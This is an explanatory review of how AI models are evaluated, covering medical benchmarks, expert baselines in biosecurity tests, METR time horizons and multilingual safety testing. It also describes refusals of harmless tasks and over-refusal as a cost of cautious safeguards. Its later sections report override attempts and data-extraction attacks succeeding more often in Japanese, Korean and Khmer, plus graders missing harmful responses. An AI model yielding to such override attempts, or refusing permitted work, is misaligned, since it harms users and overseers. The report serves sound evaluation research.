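Critics also object to HealthBench's use of physicians' opinions as the standard. Evidence-based medicine usually ranks systematic reviews and well-run trials above an individual doctor's opinion. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, points out that HealthBench has no formal link between its rubrics and this ranking. Physicians also assigned the points without a transparent reason for valuing one item over another. *GAPS* instead generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines published by medical societies and health authorities.

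A high score on HealthBench could therefore mean that a model has learned doctors' habits, including outdated ones. The contradictory advice about antidepressants makes this a reasonable worry. Basing the criteria on guidelines would let readers check them, but it wouldn't fix a benchmark that leaves out diseases common in poorer countries.

Evidence from HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark, weakens the objection somewhat. The benchmark has 525 conversations in which health professionals ask a chatbot for help. In *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) used Gemini to compare the benchmark's criteria with guidelines and other authoritative documents. They estimate that 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions are directly grounded in such a document. The physicians' opinions seem to have followed published advice most of the time.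 This may not hold for the original HealthBench, which has different conversations and criteria.

The 86% also doesn't show whose guidelines the criteria match. One change in JHealthBench-L replaced the American Heart Association's blood pressure stages with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension. The original criterion followed a respectable guideline, but the wrong one for a patient in Japan. Another change replaced a criterion about enoxaparin, a blood thinner, with one about a different form of heparin. If HealthBench Professional's criteria mostly match American documents, its 86% would be less reassuring in Osaka than in Chicago. A breakdown by the country that issued each guideline would be more useful to hospitals outside the US.

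Guidelines can differ even when doctors share the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares guidelines on osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. American guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables. Guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool that considers bone density, age, gender and about 50 other variables. Both try to identify people at high risk of a fracture, but they could reach different conclusions about the same patient.

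Bui and colleagues also describe a study by Dey and colleagues of a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health. HealthBench's rubrics penalized its India-specific dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States, and its breastfeeding advice for leaving out American federal law. The second penalty is especially hard to defend because that law doesn't apply in India.

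Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in medicine, anthropology and language technology in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should answer a medical question consistently in every language or adapt to cultural differences. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while the 170 medical professionals were divided. American medical professionals leaned slightly towards adaptation, unlike those in Germany and Spain. The question itself may partly explain the division, since someone could reasonably reject different answers for different languages but accept them for different countries.

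### When doctors depart from the guidelines

Using guidelines as the answer key creates another problem, because good doctors don't always follow them. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which doctors' care matched guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of the departures were probably poor care, but others may have reflected a patient's circumstances. The gap between these figures and 86% suggests that physicians may consult guidelines when they write a benchmark but use more of their own judgement with patients.

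They give the example of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and trouble keeping up with her medication. Her doctor recognized that one drug was causing the swelling and that another, furosemide, was treating the swelling but worsening her low potassium. The doctor stopped the first drug, reduced the furosemide and simplified her treatment, and she improved. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites medical literature, recommended more furosemide and two additional types of drug, and called its answer "guideline-directed". That answer might well have scored higher than the doctor's on a rubric taken straight from the guidelines.

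Kaul and Khurshid argue that benchmarks should make more use of patient outcomes. Outcomes would provide a check on both opinions and guidelines, but they too come from particular health systems. A treatment that works well in a hospital with daily blood tests may be dangerous in a clinic that can't do them.

The choice of standard can also determine whether a model appears to outperform doctors. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built a test from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 of its scenarios, and 50.5% of the plans fully met the reference standard. Gemini 3.8 Flash met it 83.1% of the time on 3,200 scenarios from the same source.

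The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the physicians in several ways. More than half of the 200 scenarios involved hospital or specialist care outside the physicians' usual work. Doctors also write short notes and avoid unnecessary tests, while a model can easily list every possible precaution. Only 2% of the physicians' plans contained a major deviation, such as an unsafe dose, and most of the others left something out.

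### The same patient under two guidelines

*BMJ Best Practice* has American and international editions, which allowed Bergamaschi and colleagues to test regional knowledge more directly. They compared the editions on 82 topics and used Gemini to find substantive differences, such as a different first-choice drug or diagnostic threshold. From these they created 731 pairs of scenarios. Each pair has an American and an international version, each with a matching standard. The instructions named the region, so the models didn't have to guess it.

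Seven Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 points higher on the American versions. The researchers then gave the models web search or the full text of the correct edition. The table shows the averages, with those in the first two rows calculated by adding and subtracting the reported changes.

| Help given to the models | American versions | International versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 58% | 11 points |
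| Web search | 69% | 62% | 7 points |
| Correct edition | 82% | 77% | 5 points |

The paired versions describe the same kind of patient in the same language and format, so a harder exam or a poor translation is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Web search helped only with the international versions, which also fits the idea that the models already had better information about American practice. Some responses mentioned Britain's 999 emergency number or the National Health Service but still applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment, so someone judging them by their vocabulary could easily mistake them for British advice.

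About half of the gap remained when the models were given the correct edition, so missing knowledge does not explain all of it. The models may have kept applying American rules from memory, or the international standards may be harder to apply. Giving the models the wrong edition sharply lowered their scores in both regions, so a hospital that connects a model to a foreign reference work could make the model's advice worse.

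The researchers selected only questions on which the editions disagree, so the 11-point gap is not an estimate of the average loss for a patient outside the United States. On the many questions with the same answer in both editions, the gap could be close to zero. But both editions mainly reflect wealthy countries, and the international one draws on American, British, European and other guidelines. Practice in a rural clinic in Malawi could differ much more. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios, graded the answers and were the only models tested, so similar tests with other companies' models would be valuable.

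### An exam from African medical schools

Researchers can avoid adapting foreign material by asking local doctors to write new questions. For *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) collected 15,275 medical questions in English from 621 contributors in 16 African countries. They told clinicians to use only African sources and not to copy from preparation material for the American licensing exam. They accepted at most 300 questions from each contributor so that a few people would not dominate the collection.

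About two-thirds of the collection consists of health questions a patient might ask. The main comparison with American medicine uses a smaller part, 3,910 multiple-choice questions written by experts. These experts were professors at medical schools in five countries, so the collection's larger country count overstates their geographic range.

GPT-4o did best on these questions, scoring 79%, about 9 points below its score on MedQA's American exam questions. The drop was about 6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16 for Gemma 2B, a very small model. These models are now old and their successors have probably improved on both tests, but the question of what such a gap measures remains.

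Olatunji and colleagues suggest that differences in diseases, available treatments and social conditions make the African questions harder for models trained mainly on Western data. This is probably true of some questions, since a rash can look different on darker skin and patients who reach a hospital late may need different care. But the American and African exams contain different questions, so the African ones might be harder in general. The American questions, from MedQA, had also been public for years, so models had more opportunity to see them during training.

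Models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on those that didn't, which goes against the regional explanation. Olatunji and colleagues call this counterintuitive and note that trainees had written most of the questions with place names, while professors had written the expert set, so the trainees' questions may have been easier. A question can also mention Uganda without depending on Ugandan practice. One sample question describes a woman with HIV, muscle weakness and high levels of a muscle enzyme. The expected diagnosis, polymyositis, would be equally familiar to a doctor in Boston.

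### How much the exam format matters

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) shows how large a gap can appear within a single country. The researchers collected more than 38,000 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. Some of the exams for doctors and dentists were available in English as well as Polish. The researchers then changed the format of about two-thirds of the questions to make them harder to answer by elimination.

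They made four kinds of changes:

- Where the original options grouped several statements, such as "1 and 3", the model had to pick out all the true statements itself.
- Where an option said that two other options were both correct, the researchers removed it and required the model to select both.
- For some questions, they replaced the correct answer with "None of the answers is correct".
- For others, they removed the options altogether, so the model had to write its own answer.

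After the changes, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 31 points on the Polish exams and 28.4 points on the English ones. The medical content and the country stayed the same. The similar drops in the two languages suggest that weak Polish was not the main cause.

The model had probably gained part of the lost accuracy by ruling out weak options, as on the Swiss law exams. Stricter marking may also explain part of the drop, because a model that finds three of four true statements gets no credit. The lower score therefore does not necessarily measure the model's true competence.

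Open questions introduce a different error because a language model has to grade them. Medical experts accepted 220 of 743 answers from four smaller models, while the grading model accepted 270. If it also accepted too many of Qwen3.5-122B's answers, that model's score would have dropped further on open questions with expert graders. The experts also rejected some questions as unclear or outdated once the answer options were removed.

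The drop of about 30 points is much larger than the 6 to 9 point gap between the leading 2024 models' scores on American and African exams. If one country's exam used five options and another's required written answers, that difference could easily hide a real regional gap or create a false one. Even a difference in how the exams mark partly correct answers could affect scores more than the country does.

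The Japanese and *BMJ* studies provide stronger evidence of regional differences than a comparison of two national exams would. In the Japanese study, the same response was graded differently under two rubrics. In the *BMJ* study, the format stayed the same while the guidelines changed. An African medical school could similarly ask American and local doctors to answer the same questions independently. Questions on which the two groups consistently disagreed would be good candidates for a regional test, and the rest could show whether the exam was simply harder.

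## Expert baselines in dangerous-capability tests

Before releasing a new model, leading AI developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. In 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both regarded a model as high-risk if it could automate the work of a junior AI researcher or help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons.

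These thresholds concern junior researchers and novices, but the human baseline in a chemical or biological test usually comes from experts, so a developer has to reason from experts to less experienced people.

### From a comparison to a safety decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could give a novice laboratory help that used to require a trained virologist. It can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so it picks a proxy task, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. It recruits virologists, decides how long they have and whether they can search the internet, then gives them and the model the same questions and compares the scores. If the model does much worse than the virologists, the developer may conclude that the model is below the threshold. If the model matches or beats them, the developer may add safeguards or run more expensive tests.

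In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe a score below expert performance as a natural threshold for "ruling out" risk. This threshold works only if a novice would need expert-level help. If mediocre advice were enough to get a novice past the hardest step, a model could score well below expert virologists and still be dangerous.

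A score above the experts isn't conclusive either, because a novice also needs materials, practical skill and enough understanding to ask the right questions, none of which the model's score measures. An uplift study tests the novice threshold more directly by giving some people the model and others only ordinary tools such as web search, then comparing how well the two groups do. But it takes far longer than a set of questions, so developers often rely on the questions first.

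### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the best-known tests of this kind, comes from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and asks models to troubleshoot laboratory methods. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model released in November 2026, virology experts wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The report describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Beam's score covers only the 107 questions that don't need images.

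In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used versions of the test in their safety reports. OpenAI gave its models a multiple-choice version in which they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the test-taker must pick every correct answer and no others. Reed and colleagues compared the results for two OpenAI models.

| Model | Pick one answer | Pick all correct answers |
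|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

o3 seemed no better than its predecessor on the easier version but scored 9 points higher on the harder one. Reed and colleagues suspect that scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling, so it could no longer separate the two models. The early version also had a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

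The format matters partly because it changes how often a random guess is right. With five options and a single correct answer, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If the test-taker must select every correct option, there are 31 possible combinations of one or more options, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time.

The virologists who provided the human baseline took the harder version of the test. Comparing their score with a model's score on the easier version gives the model an advantage, which the table suggests could be 15 to 24 points. A model that leads by 10 points in such a comparison might score below the virologists on the harder version, but a model that leads by 40 points probably wouldn't.

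Developers also have to decide which questions each expert should answer, since no virologist knows the whole field. According to the Beam report, the human score on a related benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, comes from sets of questions specific to each expert. This raises the baseline, because people answer what they know best. That seems right for a safety test, since someone looking for human help would presumably look for a specialist. But the model's score should then come from the same questions, weighted in the same way. Otherwise a model could appear to do worse than the experts because it answered some harder questions that none of them attempted.

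### What developers should disclose about their experts

A reader can spot such mismatches only if the developer describes the human test in detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for the participants' qualifications and recruitment, as described earlier, but also for several facts about how they took the test:

- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty
- any differences between their test and the model's, such as a shorter set of questions
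- how much time they had, and how much they used
- whether they had internet access or specialist software
- how the organizers motivated them, for example with bonuses
- any feature of recruitment that could bias the sample, such as taking everyone from one research group

The developer has to include most of this in its own report even if another organization tested the experts. The standard covers what developers report, so a developer can meet it by honestly describing a bad baseline.

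Many of these requirements draw on a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the review for several common problems. Some model reports compare a score with the "human average" without specifying whose. Samples are often too small, and evaluators sometimes save money by giving people a shorter test, which makes the human scores harder to compare with the model's. Wei and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many participants a study needs.

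The standard includes a made-up example that shows why numbers matter. Fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 68% would be above the average, but nobody could be confident that it was better than experts of this kind. To halve the interval's width, the developer would need about 60 experts. The example also reports that 13 of the 15 experts work in the United States, which shows readers how narrow the group is.

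Reed and colleagues, two of whom led the work on the standard, used it to assess three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate the standard, and the researchers chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. Even so, seven of the 23 criteria for reporting test results were entirely unmet in all three. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the developer had tried to get the model's best performance, or stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion.

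OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports gave human scores for the virology test, while Google's gave confidence intervals but no human scores. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google's chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They note that the virology comparison uses people's scores on the harder version of the test and Gemini's on the easier one.

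Comparing a model only with other models also risks what *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls "ratcheting", where each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last, even as all of them become dangerous. When a human baseline isn't practical, the standard suggests asking a panel of experts in advance what scores would worry them. This avoids the cost of testing people, but the choice of experts matters just as much as it does for a human baseline.

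The law sometimes restricts that choice. In another of the standard's made-up examples, a developer explains that its test covers knowledge under US export controls. It would have to make sure all participants were "US persons", which would greatly reduce the number of available experts. A developer in that position could have good reasons for using a panel of only US persons and still not know whether specialists elsewhere would approach the problem differently.

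### When human time is the unit

For its human baselines, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures how long skilled people take to complete each of its tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the model would complete in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. The time horizon is relevant to thresholds like the one for junior AI researchers because it describes a model's ability in terms of human work.

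Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They fit a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here, t is the time people take on a task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The formula uses t and h only as a ratio, so if METR had recruited people who took twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would double.

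Contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience set the times on the longer tasks. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. Its own employees set the times on the shortest tasks, which take seconds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task in a later version of the test.

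These are skilled people, but some engineers would be faster. In a note for METR (January 2026), one of the paper's main authors gives employees of AI laboratories as an example. Familiarity with the work probably matters more than talent. Kwa and colleagues gave five real problems from METR's own software to both contractors and the software's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81, although both solutions were good enough to use.

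METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. If the contractors' ratio held, someone who knew the project might finish it in only 7 to 24 minutes. Five problems are too few to establish a general ratio, but contractors' hours will probably overstate a model's progress toward replacing a company's own researchers.

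The treatment of failures has the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter than they are. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. If one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in three, and two more give up after six, the recorded time is about two and a half hours, although half the group needed more than six. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because contractors could earn more by giving up early and moving on to another task, an incentive that models don't have. But some people must have failed because the task was hard, and their times are left out too.

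*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates the size of these effects. Taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's recruits were consistently faster or slower than the people it had in mind by about as much as individuals differ from each other, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes in January. With an error of that size, the horizon could be as low as about 2.3 hours or as high as about 12.3 hours.

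The growth rate is much more stable. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. It changes the date on which models reach a particular horizon, but not by much when progress is fast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, would move the date by a little over four months. Even the gap between contractors and maintainers would move it by only 8 to 15 months. A safety team might consider that long or short, depending on how long its safeguards take to build.

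This reassurance holds only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. Long tasks also have fewer measured times. METR reported in January 2026 that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, while the rest relied on estimates. By May it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

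Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR *estimated* that the new long tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. Relying on estimates is understandable, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive. But it means that the strongest claims about models' abilities may rest on the fewest human measurements.

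The update also included work that a program can't easily grade, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's employees judged the results and found none of the models' designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". The expert standard here is the judgement of one organization's staff. They know a lot about evaluations, but researchers elsewhere could judge their usefulness differently, as the disagreements in *TASTE* showed.

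Nguyen and Fithian raise a separate problem, which better data on human times wouldn't solve. The time a task takes people is not a consistent measure of how hard it is for models. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. A tenfold rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

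### A weak baseline and an absurd horizon

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the longest tasks on which a model still succeeds more often than the people METR tested did. The post argues that this is a better way to track progress towards human-level ability, because people also become less reliable as tasks get longer.

METR's contractors often gave up on tasks, although they could get paid for up to eight hours on each one. Measured by METR's method, their time horizon was only about an hour and a half, shorter than the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with models' horizons.

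*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how far a weak baseline can distort the result, since that horizon is about 845,000 years. Success rates fall with task length for both the model and the contractors, so the two curves may cross only at an absurd length or not at all. If properly motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this measure would be 35.9 minutes. METR does need better baselines, according to the post, but the forecast date for reaching human level moves only from early to late 2026.

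### Errors in both directions

The mistakes described so far mostly make models look too capable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that if the people taking a test don't have enough time, tools or motivation, their low scores can lead a developer to overstate the risk. Other mistakes make a model look safer than it is.

| Problem | How the model looks | Likely effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rush, lack tools or work outside their specialty | Too capable | Too early |
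| Experts take a harder version of the test | Too capable | Too early |
| The model refuses questions that a determined user could get it to answer | Not capable enough | Too late |
| The baseline is far above what an attacker would need | Not capable enough | Too late |
| The test covers only methods its authors know | Unclear, but reassuring if it scores low | Possibly too late |

The hardest problem to notice is that a panel from a single specialty may not know every way to do something harmful. Suppose there are six methods and the panel knows four. It writes good questions about those four, and other members of the same specialty set the baseline. A model could do badly on every question and still be very good at the other two methods. Adding more experts from that specialty would make the baseline more precise but wouldn't fix the gap, because they would probably know the same four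 methods.

Even when a test covers all six methods, the average score can hide a dangerous result on one of them. A model that scores 30% on five methods and 90% on the sixth averages 40%. If experts average 60%, the model looks safe overall, but an attacker needs only one method that works. A safety report should therefore give a separate score for each area where doing so wouldn't help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes a similar point about repeated attempts at the same test, where a model's best attempt can matter more than its average because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm.

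Different experts may know different methods because of where they trained, the equipment they use or the diseases common in their region. The available studies don't show how often a developer has missed a dangerous capability because its experts didn't know a method. Outsiders would struggle to find out because developers, for good reasons, rarely publish their questions. The argument for a wider range of experts rests on the general point that people can't write questions about methods they've never heard of.

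A model might score higher with better prompts or tools, and an expert might score higher with more time or better pay. If both scores are too low, the difference between them could be wrong in either direction, and it is hard to tell which score is further off.

### The case for cautious thresholds

A developer can't simply ignore poor baselines until someone produces better ones, because it has to decide in the meantime whether to release a model. Adding safeguards too late is the more serious mistake because people could die, whereas adding them too early means that some legitimate users, including people who work on vaccines, will get refusals and the developer will lose some business.

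In the simplest version of this argument, safeguards are worthwhile when:

chance that the model is dangerous > cost of safeguards / harm they would prevent

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of safeguards, a 2% chance that a model has passed the threshold is enough to justify adding them. A developer with a noisy baseline might think the chance was 10%, and would then have good reason to add safeguards even though the model was probably below the threshold. On this view, a poor baseline calls for a wider margin of safety. For example, the developer might act when a model comes within 15 points of the experts instead of waiting for it to beat them.

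The case is stronger for open-weight models, because a developer usually can't withdraw one after people have downloaded it. If a company adds unnecessary safeguards to a model it runs on its own computers, it can relax them when it gets better evidence.

However, one could justify almost any restriction in the name of caution by assuming a large enough harm, since nobody knows the size of the harm very accurately. A threshold that every new model crosses also stops providing information. If an easy test and a badly paid panel trigger a warning every time, a safety team may begin to discount the warnings and could miss the model that really is different. Developers that use a cautious threshold therefore still need a better baseline to tell which models need the most attention.

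A wider margin also doesn't account for methods that the test leaves out. To find them, a developer needs experts from other specialties and countries to look for gaps before it recruits anyone for the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that developers share sensitive details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The same approach could apply here. The institute could bring in its own experts, compare their list of methods with the developer's, and report how many the developer missed without naming them.

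## Safety tests in other languages and who controls them

Developers train models to refuse to use dangerous abilities for people who mean harm, then test these safeguards mostly in English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It adds that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English.

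A safety test in another language can have all the problems of a translated exam. Its writers also have to decide what counts as harm, and people in different countries may disagree about that.

### Two models in ten languages

In early 2025, the international network of government AI institutes tested two models' safeguards in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. The models were Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight models from 2024 that are several generations behind today's best. The researchers call them Model A and Model B without revealing which is which.

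The English test had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions ("override attempts"). The institutes translated these into nine other languages, producing over 6,000 translated prompts, though some languages got only part of the test. Some of the translations were done by machine, and native speakers checked them. Another model graded each response as acceptable or unacceptable and recorded whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then judged the responses themselves, and the published results used their judgements where they differed from the model's.

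Annotators accepted an average of 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's. Every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. Safeguards were weakest against override attempts and generally strongest on intellectual property. English did worse than some other languages on privacy, trailing the best by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B.

| Language | Safeguards | Refusals | Grader disagreed with humans |
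|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 64% of override attempts succeeded against one model (26% in English) | Often indirect | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Inconsistent, with many irrelevant responses | Rarely outright | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | About a third of responses to override attempts unacceptable | Usually raised legal or ethical concerns | 10.6% |
| Farsi | Slightly weaker than English | Indirect, with poorer advice than in English | 8.9% |
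| French | About 1 point from English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on override attempts | Always gave reasons | 8.3% |
| Korean | 98 override attempts worked only in Korean, 29 only in English | Sometimes indirect | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | Up to 31 points between the two models | Some gave partial help first | 5% or less |
| Malay | Generally weaker than English | Usually gave reasons | 5% or less |
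| Cantonese | Similar to English | Both direct and indirect | 5% or less |

The rows aren't fully comparable. For example, the Cantonese and Farsi versions left out override attempts, the category in which other languages did worst.

The models also often replied in the wrong language. One answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu result is mostly based on English responses. Annotators accepted many other Telugu responses only because they had nothing to do with the request. A newer model that understands Telugu better might refuse more harmful requests, but it could also give useful help where these models produced nonsense. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to how safe current models are in Telugu.

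### What the grader missed

The grader missed harmful responses more often than the disagreement rates suggest. Japan's institute published a fuller breakdown for 800 Japanese responses, 400 from each model. Humans judged 111 of them unacceptable. The grader caught 52 and accepted the other 59, but it never rejected a response that humans had accepted. It agreed with humans 93% of the time while missing more than half of the harmful responses. Without human checks, the share of responses counted as acceptable would have been 93.5% instead of 86.1%.

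The grader's most common mistake was to accept responses that began with a warning but then helped with something harmful. Annotators differed in how they treated such responses. Canada's Cantonese annotator accepted one that gave details for making a deceptive video of a public figure, because the guidelines allowed it if the model added a warning, though the annotator thought this rule was questionable. Elsewhere, annotators rejected responses that combined a warning with harmful advice.

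Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses. Differences in the annotators' judgement may account for some or all of the rest.

According to Japan's institute, annotators could also see the grader's verdicts while they worked. If the verdicts influenced them, the grader's real error rate was higher than the published figures suggest.

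### Testing agents

The network's next exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on cybersecurity and the other on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In the second strand, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models graded the results, and human annotators checked them.

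The agents passed an average of 46% and 23% of the tasks. These rates are much lower than those in the first exercise, but they measure something different, since an agent could fail by helping a criminal, refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete one. In English, agents were unable to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks for technical reasons. South Korea's institute sensibly recommended reporting refusals separately.

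English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, though not for both models. The best evidence of a language gap comes from South Korea's comparison of 239 results on the same tasks in English and Korean. The agents passed 47% in English and 30% in Korean, with 50 passed only in English and 9 only in Korean. Different people annotated the two languages, but only a large difference in strictness would explain such a lopsided result. The Korean institute suggests that agents more often asked for clarification in English and proceeded without it in Korean.

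The graders disagreed with humans more often than in the first exercise, in 15% to 36% of cases for one grader and 23% to 41% for the other. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One of the graders officially supported only English. Agents' actions are probably harder to judge than written answers, as Seah and colleagues suggest. But this time the annotators also worked without seeing the graders' verdicts, so the higher figures may partly reflect disagreement that was hidden in the first exercise.

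### Local experts define the harm

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked experts which harms mattered in their own countries before they tested any models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a contest for 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. In red teaming, people deliberately look for a system's failures. These specialists looked for stereotypes in ordinary conversations with four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

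Each country's experts voted for their three main concerns, starting from a list of nine types of bias that drew on an American benchmark. India's experts put caste first and South Korea's chose physical appearance, neither of which was on the list. Vietnam's chose age, but worried mainly about prejudice against young people, because Vietnamese society gives older people more respect.

Some of the privacy questions in the network's first exercise came from a Japanese dataset, including one about whether a named pupil was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. Translated into Telugu, that question would still be unlikely to be a concern in southern India, where an author might have asked about caste instead.

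IMDA and its partner, the non-profit Humane Intelligence, then merged the countries' concerns into five categories for the contest, including one for anything unique to a country. Annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 submissions as examples of bias, and 9.5% of these were in the "unique" category. Each country had its own annotator for its regional language, but staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English submissions. A Vietnamese expert who wrote in English about attitudes to age therefore relied on Singapore's organizers to recognize the problem.

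The contest is good evidence that models repeat local stereotypes in everyday use, but it doesn't show how often. About 69% of the accepted examples were in regional languages, which could partly reflect the participants' fluency. IMDA reports that 86% took only one prompt. But the rules gave three points for a one-prompt example and only one point for a three-prompt example, so participants had a strong reason to keep their conversations short.

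IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second contest, in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. A participant succeeded by obtaining a hidden code, so nobody had to judge whether a response was offensive in Cambodia or Japan. This made scoring more objective, but also meant that local experts no longer defined the harm.

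One participant needed more than an hour to extract data from an app in English but got it immediately in Khmer. This shows that safeguards could still vary sharply between languages in 2026, though one person's experience with one app isn't enough to establish how large the gap is.

### Designing a test and being able to run it

If local experts write a test, they may still depend on others to run it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, propose a framework for studying this, with four parts:

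- **Power:** who decides what to test and how, and who controls the resources?
- **Access:** on what terms can evaluators use those resources, and for how long?
- **Adequacy:** is the evaluation rigorous, and does it suit the place it is meant to describe?
- **Independence:** can evaluators choose what to test, publish their findings and repeat the work without someone else's approval?

They divide power into two kinds. Design authority means control over choices such as which harms to test for, which tasks to use and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means control over the computers, data, funding and access to models. For instance, a university might design an excellent test but be unable to repeat it once a company's free computing credits run out.

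An institute can also control only part of a test's design. If it contributes ten tasks, it has some say over the content, but another institute may still decide what counts as passing them.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025.

| Who held authority | Projects | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
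| Africans led the design but did not control any infrastructure | 5 | Partial in three; limited to critique or analysis in two |
| Africans led the design and controlled at least some infrastructure | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

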